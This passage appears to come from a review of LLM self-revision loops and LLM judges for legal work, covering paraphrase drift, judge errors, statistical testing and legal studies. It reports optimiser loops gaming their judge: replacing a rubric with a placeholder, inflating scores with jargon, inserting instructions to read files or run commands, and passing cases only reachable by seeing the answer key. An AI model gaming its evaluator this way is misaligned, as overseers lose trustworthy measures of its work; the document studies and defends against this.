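Repeated rewriting also loses detail. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times in a row. Software that assigned diagnosis codes from the notes got steadily worse, while software that predicted whether a patient would return to hospital did about as well as before. The rewrites kept the overall picture but lost details needed for coding. A legal memo might lose an exception or a deadline in the same way.

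Larger edits do more damage. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. They asked for an edit and then for its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger into several files and merging them again. A perfect model would return the original document. The table shows the percentage of the content that survived.

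| Model | After 2 edits | After 6 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 91.4 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 86.8 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 85.4 | 71.5 |

The errors were few but serious, and nothing in the documents indicated where they were. Giving the models file-editing tools did not help. These edits reorganised whole documents, so a loop that corrects one sentence should lose much less. Newer models may also do better, but the test is relevant to any loop that regenerates a long memo in every round to fix one claim.

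Asking for a small edit may not prevent drift. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), GPT-5 mini revised essays using feedback from human experts. Even when told to make minimal edits, it changed the meaning more than people did when revising the same essays, and it shifted most of the essays in the same direction.

Results are better for short texts. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 polish 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each, with an instruction to preserve every claim and number. With randomness turned off, the first pass changed about 6 percent of the text and the last almost nothing, because each abstract soon reached a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the versions of ten abstracts and found the meaning intact in all of them.

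The weak point is using a judge to check the meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "some" to "all". Four judges then decided whether each passage still meant the same as the original. In one version only the planted word differed. In another, a model had also reworded the rest of the passage but left the altered sentence unchanged. The last column shows the results when the judges saw the reworded passage with a short checklist covering qualifications, frequency, scope and similar points. The numbers are the percentage of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved.

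| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45 | 79 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 78 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 | 23 | 0 |

Judges sometimes identified the change but still approved it. DeepSeek accepted one passage while describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but rejected the same passage when given the checklist.

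The rewording probably introduced other changes too, since 20 of 24 sampled passages showed a possible further shift in meaning. That makes the approvals worse, but it also means the planted word was not the only difference. The study did not test how often the checklist makes judges reject good paraphrases. There is some reason for concern, because GLM with the checklist rejected about 10 percent of passages in which only the heading had changed.

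For a legal loop, the safest approach is to leave sentences that have already passed unchanged. Code can compare two drafts and list every sentence that changed, including changes to words such as "may", "must" and "all". The assessor can then check those sentences against the original source. If it compared them only with the previous draft, small shifts could build up over several rounds.

### Earlier drafts as anchors

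Keeping the old draft in the generator's prompt protects the good parts, but it can also preserve the error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models hard problems either on their own or with one wrong solution in the prompt and an instruction to check that solution first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of competition maths problems.

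| Model | Problem alone | With one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61 | 47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 51 | 18 |

The strongest models lost only 2 or 3 points, while GPT-OSS 20B lost about two thirds of its correct answers. Telling the open models that the solution was wrong did not solve the problem. On a number puzzle, their new solutions still resembled the wrong one more than solutions written from scratch did. GPT-OSS 20B became less accurate with each round of revising its own answers, but taking the most common of several independent answers improved its accuracy.

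The same effect occurs in conversations. In separate work cited by Jiang and colleagues, Laban and other co-authors found that models rely too heavily on their earlier answers when a user reveals the task bit by bit. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces 70 to 90 percent of errors in such conversations to mistakes carried over from earlier replies.

Several studies have tested leaving out a model's earlier output. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models did better by starting again than by repairing their own programs. When the smallest model was asked to reflect on why its program had failed, it scored 6.1 points lower than when it started again, and produced 5.5 times as much output. For the largest model, the two methods scored about the same, but reflection still produced 2.5 times as much output. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing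 a model's previous replies from real conversations often did little harm, and partly restored its performance on maths problems.

Leaving the draft out does not suit every task, though. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) points out that a user who asks for an edit to a draft needs the model to see it. The paper also describes a model that misread a prepaid balance as zero and returned to that reading after the user had corrected it.

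For legal answers, it seems reasonable to base the choice between editing the draft and starting again on the type of fault. If one sentence has no support, the generator can edit only that sentence. If the draft relies on the wrong authority or misunderstands the question, the generator should start again from the sources and the assessor's findings, without the draft. The findings will still mention the error, as the correction did in the software contract example. Cheng and colleagues found that removing or rewriting the faulty material helped but did not fully restore accuracy, so even a summary of an old error may have some effect on the new answer.

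### Matching controls to failures

No single control covers all of these problems, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

| Failure | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores inflate within a shared conversation | Separate contexts for judge and generator | Direct, but only for GPT-3.5 (Pan and colleagues) |
| Generator and judge share blind spots | Judge from a different model family | Mostly indirect |
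| A broken prompt wins | Deterministic checks that outrank the judge | Field cases, with no comparison group (Wahi) |
| Narrow or conflicting rules pile up | Limits on edits and examples | Field cases only |
| A revision breaks answers that were right | Rollback | Six cases in Wahi's loops |
| The prompt fits only the cases used to revise it | Held-out cases | One suite of 100 cases |
| Reference answers leak | Cases no honest answer can pass | One detection |
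| A test label is wrong | Review by a person | None |

It is easy to give the judge a separate context. The judge should see the question, the sources, the rubric and the current draft, and nothing from earlier rounds. The system can still record the history for people to read.

The case for using a judge from a different model family is weaker. Pan and colleagues suspected that their author and judge shared blind spots, but they never tested a pair of different models. The medical study described earlier gives some support, since its judges ranked their own answers higher than other judges did. But *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that the inflation was not confined to a model judging itself. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), two models made different errors on about 30 percent of the questions, yet showing one model the other's answer helped only when the other model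 was stronger, and only in the first revision. That experiment tested revising rather than judging, but it suggests that a different model is not automatically a better check.

**Checks that outrank the judge.** After the failures above, Wahi rebuilt the loop so that no component could both propose a revision and apply it. A revision goes through these steps:

1. One model reads the failed training cases and explains what went wrong. It may not suggest new wording.
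2. The optimizer turns the explanation into a small set of edits.
3. Fixed code checks the edits. It rejects more than two changes to instructions or more than one new example, and any instruction to use outside files or tools. It also confirms that the prompt still works with the scoring program.
4. A reviewing model judges whether the edits are general, clear and practical.
5. The system applies the edits and runs the training cases again. It keeps the new prompt only if the pass rate is at least as high as before.

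The reviewing model cannot approve anything the code has rejected. If *M* is 1 when the edits pass the code checks, *T* is 1 when the reviewer approves them, and *R* is the pass rate on the training cases, the rule is:

- Apply the edits only if *M* = 1 and *T* = 1
- Keep them only if *R*(new prompt) ≥ *R*(old prompt)

When a revision fails a step, the optimizer has up to three attempts to fix it. If they all fail, the system restores the last good prompt.

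**Thirteen interventions.** Over about fifty iterations on ten sets of test cases, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversions.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the revision | 6 |
| Revision told the system to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| Rubric replaced by a placeholder | 1 |
| System passed a case that no honest answer can pass | 1 |

The reviewing model had approved all six revisions that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. Only the new test run revealed the drops, so reading a revision is evidently a poor way to predict its effect.

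The total of 13 needs some discounting. Both rejections for too many examples were partly due to the optimizer's instructions allowing three while the code allowed only one. The placeholder case is the failure described earlier, which Wahi says only a human audit caught. There was also no comparison loop without these controls, so the count can't show how much the controls improved the final prompts.

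The list also omits two of the worst failures, the jargon-filled introduction and the deletion of the tax rules. Both raised the pass rate, so the rule in step 5 would have kept them. The reviewing model might have rejected either, but it is a language model with the same weaknesses as any other judge. The reviewer's objections also show the optimizer what kind of revision will be accepted, so a revision that passes on the third attempt may only be better at passing review.

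Limits on edits can keep revisions small, which makes them easier to read and undo. But according to Wahi's comparison, one edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up to a large change. A small edit can also have a large effect. In GEPA, for example, trivia added to a prompt ruined a model's maths answers.

Wahi's test of content is more useful: a rule should still be correct if someone replaced every test case tomorrow. Suppose a loop adds the rule "flag any initial term longer than 24 months". The rule belongs in the prompt if the firm's policy sets that limit, but not if the optimizer inferred it because three failed cases happened to have longer terms. The wording is identical either way, so code can't distinguish the two, and each rule needs a record of where it came from. New examples in Wahi's loops must also be anonymous and must state the principle they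 illustrate rather than copy a test case.

Rules can conflict as they accumulate. *Crafter* (2026), a system that draws scientific figures, had this problem when a correction to enlarge the title was followed by one to reduce white space. The figures got less accurate, although no single round looked wrong. The system now stores each correction as a setting that it can change, and returns to the best earlier version when a round makes the figure worse.

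Adding a correction at the end of a prompt may not override an earlier rule. In one of Wahi's tasks, the prompt told the system to open a reference file that it could not reach, and four cases timed out. A new instruction at the bottom fixed two of them, and moving it to the top of the section with a statement that it took priority fixed all four.

In the largest test, Wahi used 81 contract cases to revise the prompt and held out 19 that the models proposing and reviewing revisions never saw. After one optimisation run, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of general improvement.

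The gains were nine cases out of 81 and two out of 19. Wahi also reports that rerunning an unchanged set of cases typically moved the result by up to one case, so the held-out gain, though encouraging, could easily be partly luck. Seven of the ten sets had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi used no held-out cases for those.

Held-out cases can reveal that a prompt is overfitted to its training cases. But if the same judge scores both groups, a trick that fools the judge will raise both pass rates, so the jargon-filled introduction would probably have looked like a general improvement. Catching such tricks requires a different assessor for the held-out cases, preferably an expert.

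One contract case in Wahi's tests had a faulty reference answer, which required the system to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, so when some runs passed the case, it showed that the system had seen the answers. Wahi now deliberately adds cases that no honest answer can pass, and a perfect score triggers an investigation.

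A firm could write a planted case in a few minutes, for example an ordinary confidentiality clause with a reference answer that calls it void for a reason found nowhere in the text. The firm should leave these cases out of the reported pass rate. A pass suggests that the system had access to the reference answers, but it may also come from a bug in the scoring program, and a system with access to only some of the answers might still fail the planted case.

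### What the controls leave open

Most of the evidence for these safeguards comes from one author's account of private systems that others cannot inspect. The test sets had between 9 and 100 cases, each result came from a single run, and every model belonged to one family. Wahi also lists three kinds of failure for which no deterministic control exists, including the judge that gave more weight to a stray semicolon than to an illegal contract term, and judges that reject a correct explanation because its wording differs from the reference.

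Wrong labels may be the hardest problem for a law firm, because every automated control relies on the labels being correct. If the same software labels both the training and the held-out cases, the same mistake will score well on both. An inexpensive precaution is to have a lawyer check the underlying cases whenever a revision deletes or weakens a legal rule. In the tax example, a lawyer who read the reviewer's original comment would have seen within a minute that the label was wrong.

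## Testing whether a loop reduces errors

A firm can test a loop on, say, 200 of its own past questions that the loop has never seen. It answers each one in several ways and has experts grade the answers. If the loop does better than a single pass, its feedback may not be the reason, because a loop also has a better prompt, uses more computing and often has a search tool that the single pass lacks. Each comparison below rules out one of these explanations.

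| Compare the loop with | If the loop does better, the gain is not due to |
|---|---|
| A single pass with the original prompt | Nothing yet; this only shows that there is a gain |
| A single pass with the final revised prompt | Better instructions alone |
| Several independent answers for the same computing cost, with one chosen | Extra computing alone |
| The full system with only the loop switched off | Search, templates and other parts of the system |

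### Better instructions

Huang and colleagues re-ran a Self-Refine task in which GPT-3.5 had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback did. The loop raised the share of concepts used from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. They then added a sentence to the original prompt that asked for all the concepts. A single pass reached 81.8 percent, and running the loop on those answers lowered the share to 75.1 percent.

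For a standing prompt, this comparison is easy because the firm can run the final prompt once on each unseen question. If that does as well as the full loop, the loop was useful for writing the prompt, but the firm doesn't need to run it on every question. A query prompt is harder to test this way because its final version contains findings about one question. The fairest substitute is a first prompt with all the general guidance the assessor uses, including the rubric.

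The single pass also needs the same sources as the loop. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, criticise studies in which the system searched the web to correct an answer but not to write it. If a legal loop finds the governing case only after a rejection, the firm should compare the loop with a single pass that starts with a similar search.

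A fair test also keeps the answer key out of the loop. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise answers to common-sense questions. Accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent when the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the key. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer, and accuracy fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent after two rounds.

### Extra computing

The simplest way to use more computing is to ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared this with methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion, using small Qwen models and 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks. It counted every token a method generated, including critiques. In 36 comparisons at equal token counts, repeated sampling was reliably better in ten and reliably worse in none. With the largest model, Self-Refine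 was 3.6 points behind on one benchmark and 6.3 on the other. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points, so it may have missed small gains.

In Mirzaei's experiment, the models had only their own judgement to rely on. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, also tested feedback from a program that is always right. They gave GPT-4 100 problems in each of four tasks: making 24 from four numbers, colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours, planning how to stack blocks, and the same planning task with its wording disguised.

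In the feedback conditions, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds and received all its earlier attempts. In the repeated conditions, it received the original prompt without feedback up to 15 or 25 times, until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | Single pass | GPT-4 criticises itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Repeated, up to 15 | Repeated, up to 25 |
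|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Block stacking | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Disguised stacking | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-criticism did badly on graph colouring because GPT-4 judged colourings poorly. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct ones. When the reliable program did the checking, most of the gain came from accurate checks and many attempts, and telling GPT-4 what was wrong made little difference. Repeating the prompt also took less computation per attempt, because the model did not have to process a growing history.

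Block stacking is the exception. GPT-4 solved 87 percent of the problems when told its first error, 15 points more than with 25 repeated attempts. Newer models probably use feedback better than GPT-4 did, so the exception may now be more common. Experiments with code also suggest this. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair, in which models used error messages to fix their programs over up to five attempts, with five independent attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the four models, solved 76.8 percent of problems with repair and 79.9 percent with independent attempts. The three stronger models did at least as well with repair as with independent attempts.

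*SimAuthor* (2026) describes a loop that writes scientific simulators. In 100 attempts, the loop beat the best of about 380 independent programs on all six tasks, using roughly the same number of tokens.

Together, these results suggest that feedback is worth adding when it contains information the generator could not work out alone, such as an error message or the text of a clause. A judge's general impression of a memo seems much less likely to provide this.

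For a legal loop, this comparison is most informative when it keeps the assessor and removes only the feedback. The system drafts repeatedly from the first prompt until the assessor accepts a draft or the budget runs out. If this does as well as the loop, the firm can use the simpler design. Majority voting is harder with memos, because no two are identical, but it can work for questions with a short answer, such as whether a deadline has passed.

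### Switching off only the loop

Researchers often compare their complete system with a plain model, which credits the loop with gains from their other additions. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) separates these effects. Its system extracts patient eligibility criteria from clinical trial protocols. It adds written task instructions, which the paper calls skills, and a verification loop to a basic agent. The scores below come from 40 protocols and combine missed and wrongly added criteria (100 is perfect).

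| | No loop | With loop |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 65.4 | 73.1 |
| With skills | 68.0 | 79.9 |

The complete system beats the basic agent by 14.5 points, but switching on the loop in a system that already has the skills adds 11.9 points. The loop adds more with the skills than without them, so a firm should test it in the system it will use.

A system's overall accuracy can mislead readers about whether its loop helps. Qian and colleagues report that GANDR reached 70.8 percent accuracy on 185 legal questions, 11.3 points above the best alternative. But the loop hardly ever ran, as the retry figures given earlier show, and Qian and colleagues attribute the lead to the drafting set-up and the acceptance rule.

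A loop can also have no effect because the model accepts every first answer. In Mirzaei's test of Reflexion, the smallest model judged its own answer correct on every question, so it never retried. It scored respectably because it answered each question in a single, low-cost pass.

### Who grades the answers

The test needs a grader other than the loop's own assessor, because the loop is designed to produce drafts that this assessor accepts. In the earlier three-round example, the share of accepted drafts rose from 62 to 97 percent, but the share of correct answers rose only from 70 to 88 percent.

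Baba and Chudziak (2026) report a rise in acceptance of this kind in *CAF-Gen*. Their system turns annotated student essays into formal models of the arguments. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each formal model and another reviews it, for up to five rounds. The reviewer accepted 34.6 percent of the 402 formal models on the first attempt and 91.3 percent by the end. Baba and Chudziak conclude that the loop is essential to quality.

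The researchers compared the first and final versions of ten corrected essays themselves and preferred the final version every time. This human evidence is encouraging, but ten out of ten is compatible with about a quarter of revisions bringing no improvement. The sample included only corrected essays, so it provides no evidence about bad essays that the reviewer accepted immediately.

In a separate check against the original annotations, the accepted models contained nearly all the original links between statements, but about a third of their links were not in the originals. The researchers examined another ten essays and considered most of the changes improvements. They acknowledge that no large set of correct answers exists for the features the system adds. The loop may well have improved the models, but the 91.3 percent measures only Gemini's agreement with itself.

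A firm should test the loop with expert graders who had no part in building it and don't know which system wrote each answer. Before grading, the firm should remove anything that reveals the source, such as a "passed" label. The same expert should grade the first draft and the final answer, in random order. If different people graded them, ordinary disagreement between lawyers would look like the loop fixing or introducing errors. A first draft that the loop accepted unchanged needs only one grade, which shortens the work.

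Experts should grade each claim and list what the answer leaves out, because a loop can otherwise look more accurate by deleting anything difficult. They should also grade the answers the loop did not approve. If it withholds its answers to the 20 hardest questions, the error rate among the answers it issues will fall even if it has corrected nothing.

Errors also differ in the harm they do. Suppose a firm gives a minor error, such as a wrong page number, 1 point and a serious one, such as a missed deadline, 20. The loop corrects 18 answers, 15 with minor errors and three with serious ones, which removes 75 points. It also introduces errors into eight correct answers, four minor and four serious, which adds 84. There are ten fewer wrong answers, but the client is worse off by 9 points. The firm should set the weights before anyone sees the results.

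### Two hundred questions

Suppose experts grade a single pass and the loop on the same 200 questions.

| | Loop right | Loop wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass right | 132 | 8 | 140 |
| Single pass wrong | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The loop repairs 18 answers and breaks 8, so the number of wrong answers falls from 60 to 50, a gain of five percentage points. The McNemar test is used to check whether chance could explain this gain. It ignores the 174 questions where the loop did not change whether the answer was right. If the loop made no real difference, each of the other 26 would be as likely to be a breakage as a repair, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur with probability *p* = 0.076. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test has not established a gain.

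*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) shows that the exact version of the test used above is too cautious. It recommends the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact *p*-value and gives 0.052 here. The common approximation for large samples gives 0.0499. These results fall on either side of the 0.05 threshold, so a firm that chose the version after seeing the data could pick the result it preferred.

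The size of the gain matters more than whether the p-value is below 0.05. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about ten points, so the true gain could be negligible or twice the measured gain.

A formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how many questions would settle it. With one answer per question from each system, it reduces to:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*c* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

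Here *δ* is the gain to detect and *c* is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain of that size at the 0.05 significance level. In the example, *δ* is 0.05 and *c* is 26/200, or 0.13, so the firm needs about 400 questions, or about 540 for a 90 percent chance. With 200, it would detect a real five-point gain only about half the time.

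Breakages make a gain harder to establish even when the net gain stays the same.

| Repairs | Breakages | Fewer wrong answers | Exact *p* | Questions needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 | About 150 |
| 18 | 8 | 10 | 0.076 | About 400 |
| 28 | 18 | 10 | 0.18 | About 710 |

Larger gains can be detected with far fewer questions. On a set of 185, GANDR was right on 38 questions that its strongest rival got wrong, and wrong on 17 that the rival got right (*p* = 0.006). If the loop beat repeated sampling by only two points, with the same share of changed answers, a firm would need about 2,500 questions to show it. Few firms could grade that many, so in practice a loop that shows no clear advantage over the simpler design isn't worth its extra complexity.

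These figures assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one contract are not, because misreading one clause can make several answers wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the margin of error on one reading test. The firm should therefore draw its questions from many matters.

A model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Averaging several runs per question reduces this noise but gives experts more answers to grade.

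Small tests tend to exaggerate the gains they find, a point *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) makes about language research in general. In the 200-question example, a gain has to measure about five points to count as significant. If the real gain is three points, every significant result will overstate it. Gains are also overstated when a firm tests ten versions of a loop and reports the best, so the winning version needs to be retested on new questions.

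### Reading a published claim

- Was the loop isolated? Look for a comparison in which everything else stayed the same, and for one with repeated sampling at equal cost.
- Who graded the answers? A pass rate from the loop's own assessor says little about errors, and a human check of ten examples adds little more.
- How many rounds ran? The maximum allowed is less useful than the share of questions that the loop actually revised.
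- Did the authors count breakages? A net gain can hide them, and so can a test that leaves out the answers the loop withheld.
- Were the questions unseen? Neither the revised prompt nor the stopping rule should have had access to the test answers.

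## Results in law

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 measure systems that revise their prompts or answers on legal work, and all six report gains. Two of them added the revision loop together with other improvements, so its contribution is unknown. The other four partly isolate the effect of revision, which ranges from a gain of a few points to a loss of 23.

### Gains from whole systems

The framework that Zhang and colleagues built at Yunnan University follows the four steps of the loop most closely. A module scores each draft on legal accuracy, completeness, citations, logic and professional expression. Legal experts set the weights by the Delphi method, in which a panel revises its answers over several rounds after seeing the group's views. The total is a weighted average with no minimum score for any single criterion, so high scores on some criteria can offset a low score on another. If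 the total falls below a preset threshold, a second module adjusts the prompt and a third adds material from a legal knowledge graph, a database of linked statutes, concepts and cases. The model then writes a new draft.

The researchers tested the framework on 100 question-and-answer pairs with two open 32-billion-parameter models. They compared each model alone, with a basic knowledge graph and simple search, and with the complete framework. The table gives the results for one of the models, QwQ-32B. Five legal experts scored the first three measures from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is the share of the relevant legal issues that the system identified, and precision is the share of its identified issues that were relevant.

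| Measure | Model alone | With basic graph | Complete framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Soundness of reasoning | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reliability of conclusion | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The other model, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, improved by similar amounts. Ten law professors, judges and practising lawyers rated answers on 30 disputes and scored the complete framework higher than the model alone on all five criteria.

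Because people graded these answers, the improvement is probably real, but its cause is unclear. The complete framework has a different prompt structure, a richer knowledge graph, more search methods and a loop, and no run leaves out only the loop. Zhang and colleagues give no threshold, no limit on rounds and no count of revised drafts, so the loop may have rewritten most answers or hardly any. About half of the gain in citation accuracy had already appeared with the basic knowledge graph.

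One of the sample answers also raises doubts about the grading. In answer to a question about *Liebeck v. McDonald's*, the American case about a customer burned by hot coffee, the complete framework wrote that the judge cut punitive damages to $480,000, "maintaining a 1:1 ratio with compensatory damages". But the same answer puts compensatory damages at $160,000, which makes the ratio 3:1. The expert evaluation printed beside the answer lists the 1:1 ratio among its strengths. A program that divided one figure by the other would have caught the mistake.

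*Legal Query RAG* (Wahidur, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead revises the user's question. GPT-4 scores how well each answer addresses the question, how well the retrieved passages fit the question, and how well they support the answer. If the scores are too low, another model simplifies the question while trying to keep its main idea, and the system answers again.

The full system averaged 80 percent on these three measures, compared with 65 percent for plain retrieval and 70 percent for retrieval with specially trained models. The full system also adds better search, so its ten-point gain over the specially trained models can't be attributed to the loop alone. The loop uses the same three measures to decide whether to accept an answer, and no legal expert checked the answers.

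A second test used five sets of questions that the system's documents could not answer. The two simpler systems still scored 88 percent for addressing the question, but all three systems scored below 50 percent for support from the passages, so an answer can evidently be on topic without having any basis. The full system's score for addressing the question fell to 72 percent, which might be a fault or mean that it answered less confidently. Wahidur and colleagues doubt the relevance scores from this test.

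Anyone copying the design should change two details. The published algorithm passes the rewritten question to the generator with the same passages as before, so it cannot find an authority that the first search missed, although the written description mentions a new search. The algorithm also returns the last answer when the attempts run out, even if that answer failed the quality check, instead of withholding it. Simplifying the question is also risky in law, because a detail that looks minor can decide the case. For example, "Can a landlord evict a tenant after giving notice only by telephone?" could become "Can a landlord evict a tenant?"

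### A better prompt for Swiss law exams

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the Technical University of Munich ran a cleaner test in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They used ProTeGi to rewrite a standing prompt for LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss university law exam questions in German and English. The open questions require written legal analysis, and LLM judges score the answers from 0 to 1.

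ProTeGi revises prompts using wrong answers, but an exam answer is rarely just right or wrong. The researchers therefore counted an answer as a failure if it scored lower than the original prompt's answer to the same question. They used 60 questions to find failures and another 240 to choose between prompts, and kept only the best prompt after each of six rounds. The model answered each question four times, so testing one prompt on the 240 questions meant scoring 960 answers, which few firms could pay lawyers to do.

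The final test used 2,541 questions that had not been used to revise the prompt. Four open models each answered them in a single pass, first with the original prompt and then with the revised one. The model and the questions stayed the same, so this design isolates the effect of the new prompt on the judge's score.

The researchers ran the process twice for each model, once with feedback from a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and once with feedback from a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. Both judges then scored all the resulting prompts. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

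| Model answering | Judge scoring the test | Original prompt | Tuned on strict judge | Tuned on lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Strict | 46.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Strict | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 62.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Strict | 56.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Lenient | 51.9 | 54.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Lenient | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
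| gpt-oss-120b | Lenient | 64.2 | 67.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lenient | 63.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |

When the same judge did the tuning and the scoring, scores rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points. Prompts tuned on the lenient judge also transferred better, gaining 3.5 to 12.1 points with the strict judge, while prompts tuned on the strict judge gained only 1.0 to 5.8 with the lenient one. These two ranges are on different judges' scales, and the strict judge's lower starting scores leave more room to rise. The last two columns avoid this problem, and there the lenient judge's prompts did better in seven of the eight rows, including three of the four that the strict judge scored.

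The researchers think lenient feedback worked better because the two judges flagged different problems. The strict judge mostly flagged material that an answer should have left out, so the prompts rewritten from its feedback filled up with prohibitions. The lenient judge mostly flagged omissions, so the prompts rewritten from its feedback gained general structures, such as listing the legal questions, giving the rule for each, weighing arguments on both sides and then concluding. Such a structure suits most legal questions, while a prohibition that fixes one answer may remove something useful from the next.

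Some of the prohibitions came from individual exam questions. One prompt tuned on the strict judge contains a warning not to stray from "defamation under Art. 303 StGB" to other offences. Article 303 of the Swiss Criminal Code actually covers false accusation, and defamation has its own articles. Scores rose even though the loop had put this legal mistake into instructions that apply to every question.

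The explanation is plausible and fits the prompts, but the experiment can't confirm it. The two judges differ in many ways besides leniency, and each model was run only once with each judge. The result did at least go in the same direction for all four models.

The finding applies to the judge that gives feedback, not the one that accepts answers. A lenient judge may suggest better instructions and still accept too many wrong drafts, as most of the code judges did in the study by Jain and colleagues. Combining judges also helped little. LEXam's standard score is the lowest of three judges' scores, and tuning Qwen3-32B's prompt on it gained only 0.8 points. Elganayni and colleagues attribute the small gain to judges that penalise opposite errors and so give conflicting feedback.

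Elganayni and colleagues argue that the new prompts encouraged more methodical legal reasoning. They read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found the old answers weak. The new answers restated the facts, identified the relevant provisions and worked through the analysis as German-tradition law schools teach it. In one case, the original prompt had kept the model from the right answer by limiting its choice of applicable law.

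The ten questions with the largest gains are reasonable evidence that some answers improved, but they are weak evidence about the average answer, because they are where a real improvement is most likely to show up. All ten improved answers were also longer, and the judges did not lower the scores even when they remarked on the wordiness. No lawyer graded the 2,541 test answers. The gains transferred between judges, which rules out tricks that work on only one of them, but both judges may overrate long, well-organised answers.

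The original prompt also had faults that a person could have fixed in a few minutes. It instructed the model to cite only from the "considerations" it had identified, and to state that no pertinent information was available if it had found none. This is a strange instruction for a model that receives only a question, and part of the gain may come from loosening it. Huang and colleagues similarly outperformed a loop by adding one missing sentence to a prompt.

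At least one revised prompt also had a fault that the scores did not reveal. The prompt for gpt-oss-20b, tuned on the lenient judge, tells the model to write in German, while the original told it to answer in the language of the question. Scores rose in both languages. If the model followed this instruction, some English questions got higher-scoring answers in German.

The gains probably come partly from more complete answers and partly from scoring that favors longer ones, in unknown proportions. To separate the two effects, a firm could compare the revised prompt with the original plus one sentence asking for a longer, structured answer. Lawyers would grade 100 pairs of answers without knowing which prompt produced which. Nagl, who also co-wrote the Munich study, considers a rubric judge validated against legal experts the best-supported design for comparing models. However, tuning a prompt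 requires more of the judge than ranking models does.

### Rewriting individual answers

GANDR tests revision of the query prompt, with controls that many similar systems lack. One model, the drafter, receives the question and eight passages that a keyword search retrieved from a collection of 13,090. It must write a conclusion, the rule, an explanation, an application to the facts and the conclusion again, with a citation after every claim. A second copy of the model, the critic, audits the draft claim by claim. It receives the question, the passages and the draft but not the drafter's reasoning.

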